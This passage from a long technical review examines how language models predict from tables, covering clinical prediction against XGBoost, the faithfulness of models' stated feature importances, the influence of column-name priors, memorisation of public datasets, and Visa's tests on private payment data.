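Here $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The score therefore runs from 0 (full agreement) to 2.

Suppose XGBoost's list for a patient is creatinine, urea, potassium, age and heart failure, and the language model's is diabetes, blood pressure, potassium, sepsis and heart rate. Together the lists contain nine features. Any feature missing from a list gets rank 6 there. Nine features make 36 pairs, and one checks whether the two lists put each pair in the same order. Potassium comes ahead of age, heart failure, sepsis and heart rate in both lists, which makes four pairs in the same order. Another 20 are in opposite orders, and the last 12 are tied in one list or the other. Each list has 30 pairs without a tie, so

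$$\tau = \frac{4 - 20}{\sqrt{30 \times 30}} \approx -0.53,$$

and the score is 1.53. That is almost exactly Qwen's average with only the row (1.54), so its lists usually had very little in common with XGBoost's. The score has an odd property. Two lists with no features in common score 1.71, but the same five features in reverse order score 2, which counts as worse.

Giving Qwen the evidence from XGBoost cut the average score to 0.88. The features Qwen listed then overlapped heavily with XGBoost's, and the directions of their effects matched 99.9% of the time. But Qwen predicted injury for only 13 patients, and accuracy rose by only three points. Dasula and colleagues call this shallow adoption. It probably happens because the list and the prediction are separate pieces of text, so Qwen could copy the features from its prompt into the list without using them to make the prediction. Evidence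 that high potassium raises the risk also doesn't establish how much risk is enough to answer "yes", whereas labelled patients give some indication of that.

The four examples raised accuracy far more than the evidence did but left the disagreement score at 1.40, so a lower score doesn't necessarily go with better predictions. With both additions, the score fell to 0.38 and accuracy reached 75.3%. The evidence partly reveals XGBoost's prediction, because adding up the five positive and negative effects would often give the same answer. These results therefore don't come entirely from Qwen's own medical knowledge. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this risk of leakage. They also describe the two additions as worth more together than separately. Together, the additions raised accuracy by 26.3 points, while their separate gains sum to 22.3. But the 95% interval for the combined gain runs from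 20.0 to 32.7, so the extra four points could be chance.

A bigger weakness is that Qwen's list is only its own account of what it used. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, checked such accounts by running SHAP on language models as well, which took about 440 model calls per row. They used tables on company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial workers' licences in Hong Kong. Across 250 rows of each table, they measured whether a higher value of each numeric feature raised the model's prediction, lowered it or did neither. They also asked the model whether the feature's impact was positive, negative or neutral.

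Qwen 2.5 7B, the model from the kidney study, gave the measured answer for 25% of features, or 29% when it also had to explain itself. Random guessing would give 33%. Google's Gemma 2 9B did best, at 50% and 57%. Some of the mismatch may come from asking about a feature's impact "on the classification task". A model could have called profit "positive" because profit is good for a company, while SHAP would count it as negative because it lowers the risk of bankruptcy. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that Qwen's kidney lists show the features it used. A high disagreement score could mean that Qwen used different features from XGBoost, or that it used similar ones but listed others.

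Both probably happen. AlMarri and colleagues measured how much each feature influenced the predictions of the language models and of LightGBM, a tree model similar to XGBoost. The language models' feature rankings correlated only weakly with LightGBM's, with average rank correlations of 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences.

Self-reports do better in some other tests. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine models on 15 tables. They found frequent mismatches between stated and actual reasons, but a few models were both accurate and faithful to their stated reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. But explanations in that study were more often highly misleading when they involved certain features that need expertise to explain,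 such as radiation therapy in a breast cancer table.

### The claimed inverse difficulty effect

Dasula and colleagues report an "inverse difficulty effect", in which the language model, Qwen, does worst on the patients that are easiest for XGBoost. They sorted the 300 patients by XGBoost's confidence and compared the two models' accuracy, with Qwen given four examples.

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy | XGBoost's lead (points) |
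|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 35 | 74.3% | 54.3% | 20.0 |
| 0.70–0.85 | 160 | 73.1% | 73.8% | −0.7 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 105 | 99.0% | 64.8% | 34.2 |

The accuracy gap between Qwen and XGBoost is widest where XGBoost is most confident, but Qwen's own accuracy is lowest where XGBoost is least confident. The claim that Qwen matches XGBoost on uncertain cases is true only for the middle band of XGBoost's confidence.

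These differences are also uncertain. Qwen's 54.3% comes from 19 correct answers on 35 patients, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The nine-point difference between the middle and top bands could be due to chance, but XGBoost's 34-point lead in the top band is much too large for that.

Dasula and colleagues think XGBoost is most confident about patients who fit patterns specific to this hospital's data, which Qwen could not have learned from medical text. Qwen's tendency to predict no injury could also explain some of the gap. It made 37 errors in the top band but only 12 false alarms among all 300 patients, so at least 25 of the 37 errors were injured patients it classified as uninjured. Qwen's average confidence in the top band was 0.943, slightly higher than in the other two.

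### Predicting when the language model is right

Since Qwen's own confidence was no use, Dasula and colleagues trained a second model, a calibrator, to estimate the chance that Qwen was right about each patient. Its inputs were the disagreement score, three simpler comparisons of the two feature lists, both models' confidence, and the difference between them. They tried two versions on Qwen's predictions with four examples:

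| Source of confidence | ECE | Failure-prediction AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost with Platt scaling | 0.080 | 0.710 |

Logistic regression had the lowest ECE but barely separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. The XGBoost calibrator was more useful despite its higher ECE, and correctly predicted whether Qwen was right for 77% of patients.

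However, a much simpler rule does better than this. It trusts Qwen's answer only when it matches that of the original XGBoost model. Both models were right about 196 patients and both were wrong about 44. Only XGBoost was right about 51, and only Qwen about 9. Qwen was therefore right 82% of the time when the answers matched and 15% of the time when they didn't. The rule correctly predicts whether Qwen is right for 247 patients, or 82.3%, and its failure-prediction AUC is 0.75.

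That 82.3% necessarily matches XGBoost's own accuracy because, with only two possible answers, the rule is right exactly when XGBoost is. A hospital that could apply the rule would do just as well using XGBoost without the language model. Even a perfect method of choosing between the two models would add only the nine patients whom Qwen alone got right, raising accuracy to 85.3%. Dasula and colleagues tried switching between the models according to confidence, but this did not beat XGBoost alone.

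The calibrator needs labels both to train XGBoost and to learn when Qwen is wrong, so it can't help users who have no labels and must look for warning signs in the language model's output alone. XGBoost's predictions can also be poor. In *ClinicalBench* (2024), which also used MIMIC-IV, its AUC was 0.98 for predicting deaths but only 0.61 for readmissions. When XGBoost is that weak and its prediction differs from the language model's, XGBoost could easily be the one that is wrong.

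### Larger clinical comparisons

One small model tested on one task with 300 patients is weak evidence about language models in general, but several larger studies have compared language models with trained models on patient records. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, on 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models with 11 conventional ones. Jang and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues tested newer OpenAI models. In the table below, the trained models are tree models in the first three rows and neural networks in the others. The language models had no labelled examples.

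| Study | Outcome | Language model | Its AUC | Trained model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Discharge within 24 hours | GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.847 |
| Brown and colleagues | Transfer to intensive care | GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.894 |
| Kuo and colleagues | Death after bleeding in the brain | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Jang and colleagues | Death in hospital | GPT-5.1 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
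| Jang and colleagues | Sepsis within six hours | GPT-5.1 | 0.722 | 0.897 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | GPT-5 | 0.813 | 0.943 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | GPT-5 | 0.657 | 0.825 |

The trained model does better in every comparison, by 3 to 29 points. The language models come closest when predicting deaths, as MedJev did, and fall further behind on outcomes that depend more on timing or on how a hospital works. For instance, the records for predicting discharge included logs of how staff had used each patient's file, and medical writing contains little about such logs.

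The newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant, did not show Qwen's constant confidence. The numerical risk scores they wrote ranked patients with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87 for deaths. Qwen's failure may therefore have a lot to do with its size and age, or with the question, since Dasula and colleagues asked for confidence in an answer rather than a risk.

GPT-5.3 Instant's scores still could not be read as probabilities of death. The cut-off that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms was between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3 Instant, depending on the prompt, and 0.16 for XGBoost. A doctor who read a score of 0.7 from the language model as a 70% risk of death would badly overestimate the danger. GPT-5.1 predicted sepsis less well than deaths and was also less well calibrated on it, with an expected calibration error of 0.161 for sepsis and 0.085 for deaths.

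With enough labels, a language model can itself learn to produce good risk scores. Jang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out the evidence for each outcome and then answer, without stating a verdict in between. For predicting deaths in hospital, its AUC of 0.873 matched that of the trained models, and its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.427 for a Qwen3 model of the same size without this training. A model in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), also trained on hospital records, had ECEs of 0.006 and 0.005 for predicting two kinds of readmission.

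Language models have an advantage over conventional models when labels are scarce. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) used three tables published after the language models' training data ended. They put 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients in the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and trained conventional models on the same patients. With fewer than 50 labelled patients, the language models did better on average. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o with an improved prompt and examples reached an AUC of 0.860 in predicting deaths, while the best conventional model trained on ten patients reached 0.800. A conventional model trained on so few patients is likely to be less accurate than the language model, so comparing their predictions is least reliable as a check when the language model is most useful.

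## Hidden, shuffled and swapped column names: where the model's beliefs come from

Much of the advantage that language models have when labels are scarce comes from the column names. A conventional model uses only the numbers in a creatinine column and would learn exactly the same thing if the column were called "x7". A language model's training text contains a lot about creatinine, so the name gives the model a belief about how the column relates to the outcome before it has seen any labelled rows. Statisticians call such a belief a prior. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on this prior by hiding the names, or attaching them to the wrong columns, and seeing how the predictions change.

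*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. The experiment tested five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) on 20 scientific tables with 4 to 30 columns each. The models had to predict quantities such as soil strength, tooth width or the number of daily trips from a bike-share station. Six of the tables came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, so memorised rows are an unlikely explanation for the results on those six.

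The main measure was $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with those of always predicting the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for a row, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

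With no labelled examples in the prompt, the median $R^2$ was −0.335 with column names and −13.4 without. A prompt without names is a row of numbers that doesn't show whether the answer should be near 3 or near 30,000. Names made the predictions much less wrong, but they were still worse than always predicting the average. Even if each set of predictions had been rescaled in the best possible way, the median $R^2$ would have been only 0.107, so what the models had read was, on its own, a poor guide to most of these tables.

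With five examples, the language models' median $R^2$ rose to 0.346, while that of the three best conventional models, trained on the same five rows, was −0.081. Without column names, the language models scored only 0.003, so the names accounted for most of their lead. The names mattered less with more examples, adding 0.343 to the median $R^2$ at five examples and 0.04 at 100. At 100 examples, the language models (0.865) and the conventional ones (0.846) performed about equally well.

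### Right names on the wrong columns

Column names could help just by revealing a table's general subject. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave the models five examples and varied the names. In one version they moved every name to a different column of the same table, and in another they took all the names from a table in an unrelated field.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median $R^2$ over no names |
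|---|---|
| Correct names for columns and target | 0.343 |
| Correct column names, no target name | 0.334 |
| Correct target name, no column names | 0.063 |
| Correct names, but all values rescaled | 0.234 |
| Column names shuffled, correct target name | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | −0.063 |

Shuffled names are still about the right subject, but they helped very little. Most of the small remaining gain came from the target's name, which was still correct, so a name has to match the values in its column to help much. When Ma and colleagues compared the same models on the same rows, they could not detect a difference between names from another field and no names, although names from another field seem to do some harm in the table.

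In the rescaled version, Ma and colleagues multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor of between 5 and about 32, so a model could no longer use what it had read about the typical size of a quantity. The column names still added 0.234 over a nameless prompt with the same rescaled values. Roughly two-thirds of the names' benefit therefore came from something other than typical sizes, presumably knowledge of which columns matter and in which direction.

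The gain from column names was smallest on a table about how well drugs dissolve in polymers. Its columns are molecular descriptors, whose names reveal little about the subject. CARTE, a much smaller pretrained table model that also takes column names as input, gained almost nothing from them, however many examples it was given. Telling the language models to pay attention to the names made hardly any difference, so the models were evidently already using them.

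Ma and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. They deleted every word that appeared in the prompt and counted the remaining technical terms. Showing the column names raised the count per answer from 1.0 to 13.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.6 to 17.2 for Qwen3.5-397B. On tables of tooth measurements, for example, the models mentioned incisors and molars. AlMarri and colleagues' tests of self-reported reasons showed that written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reaches its predictions. Here, though, the column names also improved the predictions, and the models were about as accurate when they answered without written reasoning.

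### Hiding the names altogether

Several other groups have hidden column names in yes-or-no and multi-class tasks. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced column names with numbers and outcomes with labels such as "Class 0". They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on six fairly recent tables, with no labelled examples. Hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 20 percentage points across all 24. Every model lost accuracy on both of the synthetic tables, which dated from 2025, so memorised rows are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

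Part of that loss came from hiding the class labels, rather than from missing knowledge about the columns. Without the labels or any examples, the model had no way to know which class was which. On a table of brain tumours, DeepSeek-V3 classified 89% of patients correctly when the names were shown and 34% when they were hidden. There were only two classes, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 66% of the time. On a breast cancer table, the four models lost only 0 to 8 points, because their accuracy was already low with the names, at 54–57%.

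Models built specifically for tables can also depend on column names. According to *Data Language Models* (2026), removing the names lowered the average AUC of TabuLa-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on tables, by 0.071. The average AUC of ConTextTab, another model that reads column names, fell by 0.075. An independent test would be useful because the paper promotes a competing model, whose average AUC fell by only 0.012. Researchers also hide names to check whether a model has memorised a table, as in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025).

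Hiding the column names doesn't always remove the meaning, because the cells can also contain words. Nine of the tables Ma and colleagues used had entries such as "male" and "female". When they replaced these entries with codes, showing the column names raised $R^2$ by 0.274, and restoring the original words raised it by another 0.214. A company that renames its columns but leaves readable categories in them therefore hides only part of the information the model can use.

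How well a language model does with meaningless columns also depends on how many there are. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables in which each column was a random mixture of all the original ones. These mixtures keep much of the information, but no text could describe what they mean. The prompt contained all the labelled training rows. Across 31 datasets, the performance of eight conventional models held steady or improved as the number of columns grew, while Claude's got worse. With about 16 or more columns, Claude was usually no better than always choosing the most common class.

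That seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' results, in which models without names reached a median $R^2$ of 0.825 from 100 examples, on tables with up to 30 columns. The mixing may explain the difference. In an ordinary table, a model can do well by finding two or three informative columns, even without their names. In a random mixture, the signal is spread over all the columns, so the model has to combine many of them. If so, a language model without useful names can still learn from examples, but mainly when a few columns carry most of the signal.

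### The TabLLM test, repeated with neutral names

TabLLM, the 2022 method that turned rows into short sentences, included an early test that compared correct column names with shuffled ones. The correct names gave a much higher AUC, but shuffled names can mislead a model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of correct names from the harm of wrong ones.

Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, repeated the test on the same nine tables and added a third version with neutral names such as "feature_001". The differences in AUC with no labelled rows were:

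| Table | Correct minus shuffled | Correct minus neutral | Neutral minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |
| Car | +0.409 | +0.300 | +0.108 |
| Jungle | +0.230 | +0.025 | +0.206 |
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |

The original conclusion holds on average, with correct names beating neutral ones by 0.088, but it fails on some tables. On Credit-g, a table of loan applicants, correct names were no better than neutral ones, so the whole difference in the original test came from shuffled names hurting the model's performance. On Bank, the model did better with shuffled names than with correct ones, although correct names still beat neutral ones.

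Neutral names can also affect the results. Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning the same numbered labels, such as "feature_001", to the columns. The average benefit of correct names was positive under all of them, ranging from 0.088 to 0.124. On Jungle, however, the benefit ranged from −0.020 to +0.083, with both ends clearly different from zero, so whether correct names helped on that table depended on which column got which label.

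They also judged that only one of 18 published claims that some kind of knowledge about a table's contents improves prediction rested on a comparison that isolated the benefit. The main comparison by Ma and colleagues has a similar weakness, because removing the names also changed the prompt's layout. But they also ran a version with a fixed layout, which described each column either by its name or as "input variable 1", "input variable 2" and so on. Names still added 0.305 to the median $R^2$, so the layout explains little of their result.

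Correct column names helped TabLLM less as it received more labelled rows, which were used to train the model further instead of going into its prompt. On average, correct names added 0.088 to its AUC with no labelled rows, 0.073 with four, 0.035 with 32 and 0.007 with 512. The benefit fell steadily on only two of the nine tables, but the average matches the pattern that Ma and colleagues found for newer models that received examples in a different way. With enough labelled rows, a model can learn from them most of what it would have learned from the names.

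### Swapping the width and depth of a beam

In most real tables, the column names and the labelled rows suggest the same relationship. A model could predict well from either, so such tables can't show how it weighs the two. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles.

One task concerns a beam that is supported at both ends and loaded in the middle. If the length, load and material stay the same, the beam sags by

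$$y = \frac{C}{w\,d^3},$$

where $w$ is its width, $d$ its depth (its height from top to bottom) and $C$ a constant that the prompt doesn't reveal. Depth matters much more than width, which is why builders stand floor joists on edge.

The prompt contained five examples, all of square beams. Suppose $C$ is $10^8$ with measurements in millimetres. A beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep then sags by 1 mm, and one measuring 200 by 200 sags by 0.0625 mm. Since the two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every example, the numbers can't reveal which of them is the depth. Then the model has to predict the sag for $x_1 = 200$ and $x_2 = 100$. If $x_1$ is the width, the answer is

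$$\frac{10^8}{200 \times 100^3} = 0.5 \text{ mm},$$

and if $x_1$ is the depth, it is

$$\frac{10^8}{100 \times 200^3} = 0.125 \text{ mm}.$$

Swapping two names changes the correct answer fourfold, although every number in the prompt stays the same.

Ma and colleagues compared each prediction with the prediction for the same two inputs in reverse order. Their relation score is

$$T = \frac{\log \hat{q}}{\log q},$$

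where $\hat{q}$ is the first prediction divided by the second, and $q$ is what that ratio should be if the original names are right. For the beam, the correct ratio is 0.5/0.125 = 4. A model that predicts 0.5 and 0.125 scores 1, one that gives the same answer both times scores 0, and one that reverses the two answers scores −1. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.2 point the right way but differ only twofold, so they score log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

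The median score in the beam task was 0.95 with the original names, 0 with neutral descriptions such as "first geometric dimension", and −0.82 with the names swapped. Across all 25 tasks, swapping the names moved the score in the expected direction in 92% of comparisons and changed it from positive to negative in 69%. Gemini 3 Flash followed the names most precisely. Its typical prediction was within 0.7% of the value the formula gives with the names in the prompt, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2's was off by 56%.

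Swapped names reversed these predictions, while shuffled names in the real tables were mostly just unhelpful. The values are a likely reason for the difference. Width and depth had the same unit and range, so nothing looked wrong after a swap. In a real table, shuffling might label a column of weights as a temperature, and the numbers or the examples could then reveal the mismatch. A mislabelled column is probably most dangerous when its values are plausible under the wrong name.

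### How many examples it takes to overrule a name

Ma and colleagues next gave the models examples that contradicted the column names. In 12 of the tasks, they replaced one to five of the five ambiguous examples with rows that followed the swapped formula. Such a row might describe a wide, shallow beam that sags as little as a narrow, deep one should. They left the original column names in the prompt.

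With neutral names, the models largely followed the new examples, and five of them brought the median score to −0.86. With the original names, the median fell only from 0.89 to −0.24. That shift took about 2.4 contradicting examples when the names were neutral. Ma and colleagues summarise this resistance in the prior weight:

$$\text{prior weight} = \frac{T_{\text{names}} - T_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - T_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

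The prior weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the predictions follow the names regardless of the examples. With five contradicting examples, the median scores give a prior weight of (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. The average over one to five contradicting examples was 0.43.

It varied widely between models. To describe the variation in more detail, Ma and colleagues ran a longer test with 20 examples and fitted a simple model of Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief gives way to evidence at a fixed rate. The names set a starting probability for the original formula, and each contradicting example multiplies the odds of the swapped formula by a constant. If the starting probability is $p$ and the constant is $r$, the two formulas become equally likely after

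$$k = \frac{\log\left[p/(1-p)\right]}{\log r}$$

contradicting examples. For Gemini 3 Flash this is log 11.5 / log 1.52, or about six. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the other models. It is only a rough guide, because $p$ and $r$ are medians over 12 tasks.

| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability $p$ | Odds multiplier $r$ | Examples to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
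| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 | Poor fit |

For the first four models, a fit to prompts with at most five contradicting examples predicted fairly well how the prior weight would decline with 8 to 20 such examples. The fit failed for DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved towards the examples faster than predicted.

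The models held to the column names much more stubbornly in some tasks than on average. In one task, the strength of a soil is its cohesion (how well it sticks together) plus 0.36 times the stress pressing on it. A soil with a cohesion of 100 kilopascals under a stress of 200 has a strength of about 173, and swapping the two roles would make it 236. The median score was 1.00 both when none of the five examples contradicted the names and when all five did. With neutral names, the same five contradicting examples brought the score to −0.97, so the models could learn the swapped formula from them. Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the names even when all 20 examples in the longer test contradicted them. At the other extreme, a task about the combined bending and twisting of a shaft had a prior weight of only 0.17.

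A strong prior helps when the column names are correct and the examples are ambiguous. With 20 ambiguous examples, Gemini 3 Flash's total error was 17% of the sum of the true values, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a model with a strong prior also gives little weight to the first few rows that contradict what it learned in training. Ma and colleagues note that new scientific observations are often few and at odds with established knowledge, and suggest using models with weaker priors when that is likely.

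A low prior weight doesn't by itself make a model a good choice for such data, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 was barely influenced by the names, but it also learned little from each example. GPT-5.2 looks better suited, since it started with a fairly strong belief but changed it after about three contradicting rows. These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary tables, because the examples had no noise and only two formulas were plausible. In the clinic where young patients are sicker than old ones, many individual patients would still fit the usual rule, so a model might need far more than six labelled rows to override its belief about age.

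### Systematic errors without a measure of confidence

A table's rows share column names, so a mistaken belief about a column affects every row in the same way. Suppose someone swaps the width and depth labels of the beams. A model that follows the labels will give $(d/w)^2$ times the true sag. It will understate the sag of beams that are wider than they are deep, and overstate it for beams that are deeper than they are wide. Asking the same model again would probably produce the same mistake, so agreement between its answers wouldn't show that they are right.

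These experiments don't explain why a model would state such a mistake with confidence. Ma and colleagues asked for a single number and didn't collect the model's confidence in it, while Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy and Sheem and colleagues measured mainly AUC. A prior weight of 1 means that the examples didn't change the prediction, but the model could still report only 60% confidence in it. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Garnelo and Czarnecki, who read Claude's reasoning about columns without meaning. In some cases Claude wrote that it would guess, and in others it stated rules that its predictions didn't follow.

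The assurance therefore needs a separate explanation. Instruction tuning, which pushed the census scores towards 0 and 1, is a good candidate.

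## Private payments and newly made tables: tests on data the model cannot have seen

Researchers mostly test language models on public tables, which may have been in the models' training data. Some of these tables have been online for decades, along with tutorials that explain which columns matter and what accuracy to expect. A high score on such a table may come from memorization, which won't help a user whose table is private to a company.

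### Tables the model has already read

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, looked for this kind of memory in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model part of a table's file and asked it to continue the text exactly. Depending on the test, the model had to supply the rows after the opening ones, a row from a random place in the file, the first token of such a row, or one unusual value such as a passenger's name. Nobody can work out a passenger's name from the other columns, so exact answers show that the model has seen the file. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular tables, and GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of Iris, a table of flower measurements from the 1930s. Neither model showed this memory for five tables that were not freely available online before 2022.

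To measure how much memorisation helped, Bordt and colleagues rewrote the tables so that the prediction problem stayed the same but the text no longer matched the original file. With 20 labelled rows in the prompt, GPT-4 predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic with 96% accuracy from the original file. Accuracy fell to 82% after some irrelevant digits and the names were changed, and to 80% after the columns were renamed and the values rounded, close to the 79% achieved by logistic regression. Across five memorised tables, GPT-4 lost about six points on average, while on the newer tables the rewriting made no clear difference.

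A model can know a lot about a table without being able to recall it word for word. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* repeated the recall tests on smaller open models and found no trace of Adult, a widely used table of census incomes. It then hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to pick the true values from five options. All six models beat random guessing on Adult and Titanic, and most did on a credit table and Iris, but none did on the other four public tables.

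A model can beat random guessing without remembering any rows, though. The models still did fairly well on Titanic after the researchers redrew each column separately, which left no real rows to remember. Some of their success must therefore come from knowing which values are common. The study also didn't measure how much this knowledge raises a model's score when it predicts outcomes.

Garnelo and Czarnecki found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised some tables, even when it saw them without column names. They gave it labelled rows from every class of a table except one, then asked it to classify rows from the missing class. Conventional models always score zero on this test because they have never seen the missing label. Claude recovered almost all the labels for Iris and for a breast cancer table, and many of those for tables of wines and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki concluded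 that it had memorised all four tables and sensibly left them out of their other tests, but memory may not fully explain the results. The classes in these tables are easy to tell apart, so a model could notice that some rows look unlike all its examples and give them a new label.

Training a model specifically on tables makes it more likely that the model has already seen the test data. TabuLa-8B is a version of Llama 3 8B trained on about four million tables, and its developers estimated that up to a third of their test tables might be among them. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined 165 of the test tables and found that one, on American women's employment, was in the training data in full. TabuLa-8B's accuracy on that table was 99.6%.

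The model's median advantage over always choosing the most common answer was only 2.5 percentage points on yes-or-no tables, and it was slightly negative on tables with several unordered classes. On one table about strokes, its accuracy was 94.9%, the same as predicting "no stroke" for everyone. Most of its apparent skill came from a third kind of task, choosing which quarter of the range a number falls in, where its median advantage was 32.6 points. Many of the best results on this task were for share prices, where other columns can reveal the answer.

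### Ten thousand private payments

Testing a model on data that was never public is the best way to keep it from answering from memory. *VRLLM*, a November 2026 paper from the payment company Visa, is named after a small Llama model that Visa's researchers trained on billions of the company's payments. They also gave 10,000 payments to general language models without any labelled examples. The prompt described each payment's hundreds of fields in words. One in ten of these payments had the positive outcome, but Visa doesn't disclose what that outcome is.

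The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7 and several older models, as well as two decision models, one from OpenAI and one from Perplexity. The researchers measured recall, the share of positive payments a model catches when it may wrongly flag only a fixed share of the negative ones. Visa also does not disclose that fixed share. They also measured PR-AUC, which is high when positives are concentrated near the top of the ranking. Random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.10 on these payments.

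Every general model had a recall of zero. On a larger set of payments, Visa's own production model caught 37.5% of the positives and VRLLM caught 38.3%. The task is hard even with labels. XGBoost, trained on the same data as VRLLM, caught only 6.5%, perhaps partly because it treated merchants and other categories as numbers on a scale.

The general models' PR-AUC rose with each generation, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models. Newer models therefore contain more knowledge relevant to these payments, but not enough to be useful at Visa's cut-off.

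Zero recall can also result from coarse scores. Although the researchers allowed a thousand different values, GPT-6 Astra used 266 of them and Claude Fable 5.1 used 114. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's decision service used between 40 and 49, so an average of more than 200 payments shared each score. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to all 1,000 positive payments and to 1,000 of the 9,000 negative ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Each positive payment beats 8,000 negatives and ties with 1,000, so the AUC is excellent:

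$$\text{AUC} = \frac{8{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000}{9{,}000} \approx 0.94.$$

But flagging any payment at 0.9 means flagging all 2,000, which wrongly flags 11% of the negatives. If the company tolerates only 1%, it cannot flag any payments and its recall is zero, unless it picks among the tied payments at random. Asking for more digits would help only if the model had information that distinguished the tied payments.

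The average scores reveal confident errors more directly. The last column below weights the two averages by the shares of positive and negative payments.

| Model | Average score, positive payments | Average score, negative payments | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 0.84, but only 10% of the payments were positive, so its ECE was at least 0.74. Perplexity's model gave almost every payment a score between 0.59 and 0.69, which looks like uncertainty but is far above the 10% base rate. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed differently, giving half the payments a score of about 0.02 or less and at least a tenth a score above 0.85. These scores would be reasonable if nearly all of that tenth were positive, but a model that identified positives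 that well would have easily beaten Visa's production model.

The three models with the best rankings had average scores between 0.06 and 0.11, close to the 10% rate of positive payments in the test data. The researchers describe this as better calibration to the base rate, but some of the match is probably luck. Positive payments are extremely rare in Visa's real data, and the researchers created the 10% rate by sampling. If the prompt didn't state that rate, a model with perfect knowledge of ordinary payments would have given a lower average. Individual scores can also be wrong even when the average matches the base rate.

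The best models may have relied partly on a general association between larger payments and higher risk. They gave higher scores to larger payments, and so did VRLLM, even after training on billions of labelled rows. When the researchers changed the price band of negative payments from the lowest to the highest, VRLLM's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.61. Yet the share of positives in its training data was similar in every band, between 30% and 37%. The researchers suggest that the association came from the original Llama model and survived the training. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because size could still predict risk among payments that are otherwise alike, and changing only the price band produces some combinations that never occur in real payments.

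Shared beliefs would also explain why many of the models' rankings were similar. The rankings from Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1) correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.86. Gemini 4 Argon's ranking correlated at no more than 0.44 with any other model's, although it separated positive from negative payments by as much as Claude Fable 5.1's did (an average of 0.15). A user who trusts an answer because several models agree on it may be treating one shared belief as several independent ones.

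### Tables released after training

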